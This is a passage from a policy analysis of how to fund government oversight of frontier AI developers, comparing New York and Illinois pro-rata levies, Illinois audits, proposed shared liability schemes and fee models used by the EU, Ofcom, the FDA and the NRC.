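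| Equal | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Computing power in use | $2.9 million | $1.8 million | $3.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Group revenue | $6.5 million | $3.2 million | $0.2 million | $0.07 million |

Anthropic's bill is more than 30 times as large with equal shares as with revenue-based shares. The law already uses group revenue to decide which companies count as large, so it could also use it to set the shares. But Google and Meta could reasonably object that most of their revenue comes from advertising, which the office doesn't oversee.

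The department has mixed these approaches before. It charges cryptocurrency companies partly by size, sorting them into small, medium and large by the value they hold for customers and the number of transactions they make in New York (CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*). It then divides its remaining costs equally among all the companies it licenses (Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know*). If it recovered half of the $10 million through equal shares and half in proportion to revenue, Anthropic would owe about $1.3 million. Even a modest equal charge would therefore make up most of the smaller companies' bills.

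The sums will probably be small at first. The office hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Twenty staff at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, less than 0.001% of the four companies' combined revenue.

Illinois uses the same $500 million threshold and also leaves "pro rata" undefined. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (formerly SB 315), each large developer pays its share of the state's estimated costs for the year plus any deficit from earlier years. If the state budgets $3 million and spends $4 million, it can collect the other $1 million later. This protects the agency when it underestimates its costs, but also gives it less reason to estimate accurately.

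Both levies could end if a court ruling or an act of Congress invalidates the state laws they depend on. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

### Who pays for the Illinois audits

From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York has such a rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer picks the auditor and pays it directly, on top of the fee to the state. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's results.

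This arrangement is closer to equal fees than to a proportional levy, because much of the work in an audit is the same for any developer. If an audit cost $1 million, it would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company just above the threshold and 0.00025% of Google's. The real difference would be smaller, since companies with more models and staff take longer to audit.

The audit is also a limited public good. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that it checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, not how capable a model is or whether its safeguards are adequate. A developer with a vague framework could pass easily. Still, the developer pays for the audit and must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days, so competitors, customers and other governments can read it.

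A proposed second version of New York's RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and could restrict developers' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### Other AI proposals

California considered fees before either state did. Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, would have created a Frontier Model Division and let it charge developers enough to cover its reasonable costs. Legislators removed the division in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. The bill set its main size threshold by model rather than by company, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would also have required developers to hire auditors every year from 2026. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, uses the $500 million revenue threshold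 but charges no levy.

The federal bill to make the American testing centre permanent relies on general taxation, although the industry could afford to fund the centre. A levy that split the $28 million NIST requested for the centre among Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in proportion to revenue would cost Google about $18 million and Anthropic about $200,000.

The EU's AI Act has no levy to fund the AI Office, but it requires the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems to reduce their fees for smaller companies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed charging developers for some certification tests that it would run itself, but these charges would not cover general oversight. Britain pays for its AI Security Institute out of taxes.

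In the US, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, October 2025) suggests that if one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the others should cover the rest. Suppose a developer causes $100 billion of damage and can pay $40 billion. Three other developers, judged to account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the remaining industry's risk, would owe $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion.

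Friedman would estimate each developer's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. He bases the scheme on American deposit insurance, in which riskier banks pay higher premiums. A large developer might have to pay for a careless one's mistakes, so it would have a strong reason to share safety tools with that developer. Competitors would also have a reason to watch one another.

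The formula is the weak point because its three inputs measure a developer's size much better than its care, so a cautious developer and a reckless one of the same size would owe the same. With these inputs, the surest way for developers to reduce their share is to shrink, although Friedman argues that they would do so by reducing their risk. Deposit insurers can measure risk better because they have decades of bank failures to learn from.

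Spreading the cost could also tempt developers to take more risk. Friedman's main answer is that other developers should pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. He also thinks some temptation might be useful, because developers that expect recklessness from their peers have more reason to police them. That seems optimistic, since a developer often can't see what a competitor is doing internally.

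### Fees in other industries

Four established schemes divide the costs of oversight in quite different ways.

| Scheme | What the fee depends on | Relief for small firms | Size of the fees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU | Only services with at least 45 million users pay | About €45 million in total for 2023 |
| Ofcom, online safety (Britain) | Worldwide revenue from regulated services | No fee below £250 million, or if British revenue is under £10 million | 0.02% to 0.03% of revenue, by an early estimate |
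| Food and Drug Administration (US) | Each application to sell a new drug | A company with fewer than 500 employees can get its first application free | $4.7 million per application with clinical data, fiscal 2026 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | Hours of review, plus an annual fee per reactor | Reduced fees for small holders of some licences | A little over $5 million a year per reactor |

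Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission estimates the cost of supervising very large online platforms and search engines and divides it among them according to each service's average monthly users. Each company's fee is capped at 0.05% of its worldwide net income, though news reports sometimes describe this cap as the rate. For 2023, TikTok owed €3.9 million and Meta owed €11 million. Meta's fee was about 0.05% of its 2022 profit, so it had evidently reached the cap.

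A cap based on profit helps companies that lose money, whatever their size. Amazon owed nothing because it made a loss in 2022. Meta complained that this left profitable companies to pay a disproportionate amount, just as the cap in the three-developer example shifted costs onto the other two. The effect would be much bigger for AI. OpenAI's ChatGPT search had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, but OpenAI made a large loss that year, so the cap would reduce its fee to zero, while Google would owe tens of millions.

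In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The judges held that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a separate legal act that lays down general rules, not in the fee decisions themselves. The court kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the rules (Law Society of Ireland's *EU court annuls decision on DSA fees* (2025)). The judges did not decide whether it was fair to count users with outside companies' data (Tar and Newman's *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* (2025)).

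The ruling isn't binding in the United States, but it suggests where New York and Illinois are likely to have trouble. The term "pro rata" leaves open how to measure each company's share, which is what the companies will argue about. New York's law lets the new office make regulations, and the office would be wise to publish a formula before it sends the first bills.

Ofcom's scheme comes closest to the proportional rule in the example. A platform with £1 billion in qualifying revenue would pay £200,000 to £300,000 under the early estimate. Some AI developers may already be liable for the fee, because Britain's Online Safety Act can cover chatbots that search the web.

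American drug and nuclear regulators charge mainly for the work a company causes. A drug company with $50 billion in revenue pays the same for an application as one with $500 million. Operators also pay the same annual fee for every reactor, although Grand Gulf in Mississippi can generate more than twice as much power as Ginna in New York. An AI regulator could charge for each new frontier model it examines and waive the fee for a small developer's first examination. Companies would then pay for the work they create, but they might save up improvements for one big release, which could be harder to test than several small ones.

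### Exempting small developers

An exemption makes unequal payment part of the law, which is awkward if the levy is meant to stop some developers from relying on others. In the example, the smallest developer would benefit fully from a $65.2 million oversight body without paying for it.

But it would have paid only $200,000, and the state has to spend money to assess and collect each fee. An exemption this small is a minor subsidy, and a 0.3% increase in the largest developer's bill is hard to call exploitation.

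The stronger argument against exemptions is that smaller, specialised models may be just as dangerous as large ones. Newsom raised this objection when he vetoed SB 1047, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. New York's law partly addresses it. Only large frontier developers pay the levy, but every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and publish a report on each new frontier model. Small developers are still exempt from some duties, including publishing a safety framework, and the computing threshold excludes specialised models altogether.

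### Depending on the companies for money

A regulator that depends on fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. Fees cover about two thirds of what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on regulating human drugs, and nearly the whole budget of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The drug industry renegotiates its fee programme with the FDA every five years, and in return the agency commits to deadlines for reviewing applications. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before those deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

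This evidence is more about deadlines than fees. A legislature could impose the same deadlines on a taxpayer-funded agency, and it could collect fees without letting companies negotiate the terms. Developers must pay the New York and Illinois levies, which cover the state's costs, whether or not they agree with the state's decisions.

An oversight body funded by levies depends more on each company when few companies pay. In the three-developer example, one company provides 92% of the money, and if it moved its business elsewhere, the other two could not easily make up the loss. A reserve fund and some money from general taxation would help, though taxpayer funding has its own risks, as the American testing centre's small budget shows.

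Illinois's auditors are in a weaker position than its regulators because developers choose them. The law bars a developer from tying an auditor's pay to the results, but not from hiring a more lenient firm the following year. If the state chose the auditors and paid them from the levy, developers would still bear the cost but could no longer pick who audits them.

### Staying below the threshold

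Any threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay below it, and how strong that reason is depends on the formula. If five developers split a $10 million budget equally, a company whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would owe $2 million instead of nothing. If it split the budget with the four companies in the New York example in proportion to revenue, it would owe about $8,000.

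A company can't avoid either state's threshold by splitting into businesses with the same owner. Both laws add together the revenues of all companies under common control, so two halves of a $600 million business would still count as one. A large investor without control isn't an affiliate, so its revenue isn't added.

The more serious gap is that revenue is a poor guide to what a young AI company can do. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without selling a product. If it trained a frontier model, it could stay below the revenue threshold as long as it sold nothing. A law could close this gap by counting spending on computing power as well as revenue.

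Legislators can also remove the jump in the fee at the threshold by charging only for revenue above it. In the three-developer example, the $60 billion developer would then pay $60.6 million and the $5 billion developer $4.6 million. A company that grew slightly past $500 million would owe almost nothing. In Illinois, it would still have to pay for an audit, which could easily cost more than the fee.

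### Foreign and open-weight developers

A levy could leave American companies paying for oversight while foreign competitors pay nothing. The state laws cover any developer, including a foreign one, whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, that means practically every major frontier developer in the world. But New York would find it hard to collect from a Chinese company with no American office or bank account. Once the company has published a model's parameters, blocking its website would not remove the copies already downloaded.

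Other developers fall outside both laws because they use too little computation in training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold in both laws. An efficient developer can therefore produce a strong model without becoming a "frontier developer", wherever it is based.

A foreign developer's refusal to pay would do little financial damage. If the $5 billion developer in the example were foreign and didn't pay, the $60 billion developer's bill would rise by about 8%. The fees are also too small to decide which company wins customers. A state that still wanted the money could charge the cloud companies that host foreign models for American customers, but it couldn't collect from people who run a model on their own computers.

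A levy can't give regulators authority over a developer that ignores it. A well-funded office in New York can test that developer's published models but can't make the developer change them. The tests may still be worth paying for, because the office can use the results to warn everyone else what the models can do.

### Why no AI levy binds states

New York can make Google pay because it can fine Google and bar it from operating in the state. No institution has that kind of power over the United States or China. The UN sets its members' contributions by a formula, but it can do little when a large member doesn't pay, as the American arrears show.

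The European Union comes closest to a size-based levy for AI oversight. Its members owe most of their contributions in proportion to national income, under rules that the EU's courts can enforce, and part of that money pays for the AI Office. In that sense, Luxembourg already pays a fixed share of European AI oversight. Under the AI Act, member states may also have to pay fees when they use its panel of independent experts. But these states gave the EU its powers over decades and for much larger reasons than AI.

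A worldwide levy would need the consent of every state that paid it. A state that now gets British test results for free would lose by joining unless the levy bought it something more. States would also have to agree on how to calculate each one's share. The United States would pay the most under a levy based on AI investment, while India and China would pay the most under one based on population. Neither the United States nor China is likely to fund an inspector that might report on its laboratories to the other.

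Under a 1992 treaty, companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member country pay into an international fund that compensates victims of tanker spills. They pay per tonne, so the largest importers pay the most, and governments mainly have to report how much oil each company received. An AI treaty could likewise charge companies by revenue or computing power instead of using money from national treasuries. It would still bind only the countries that joined. The United States never joined the oil fund and set up its own.
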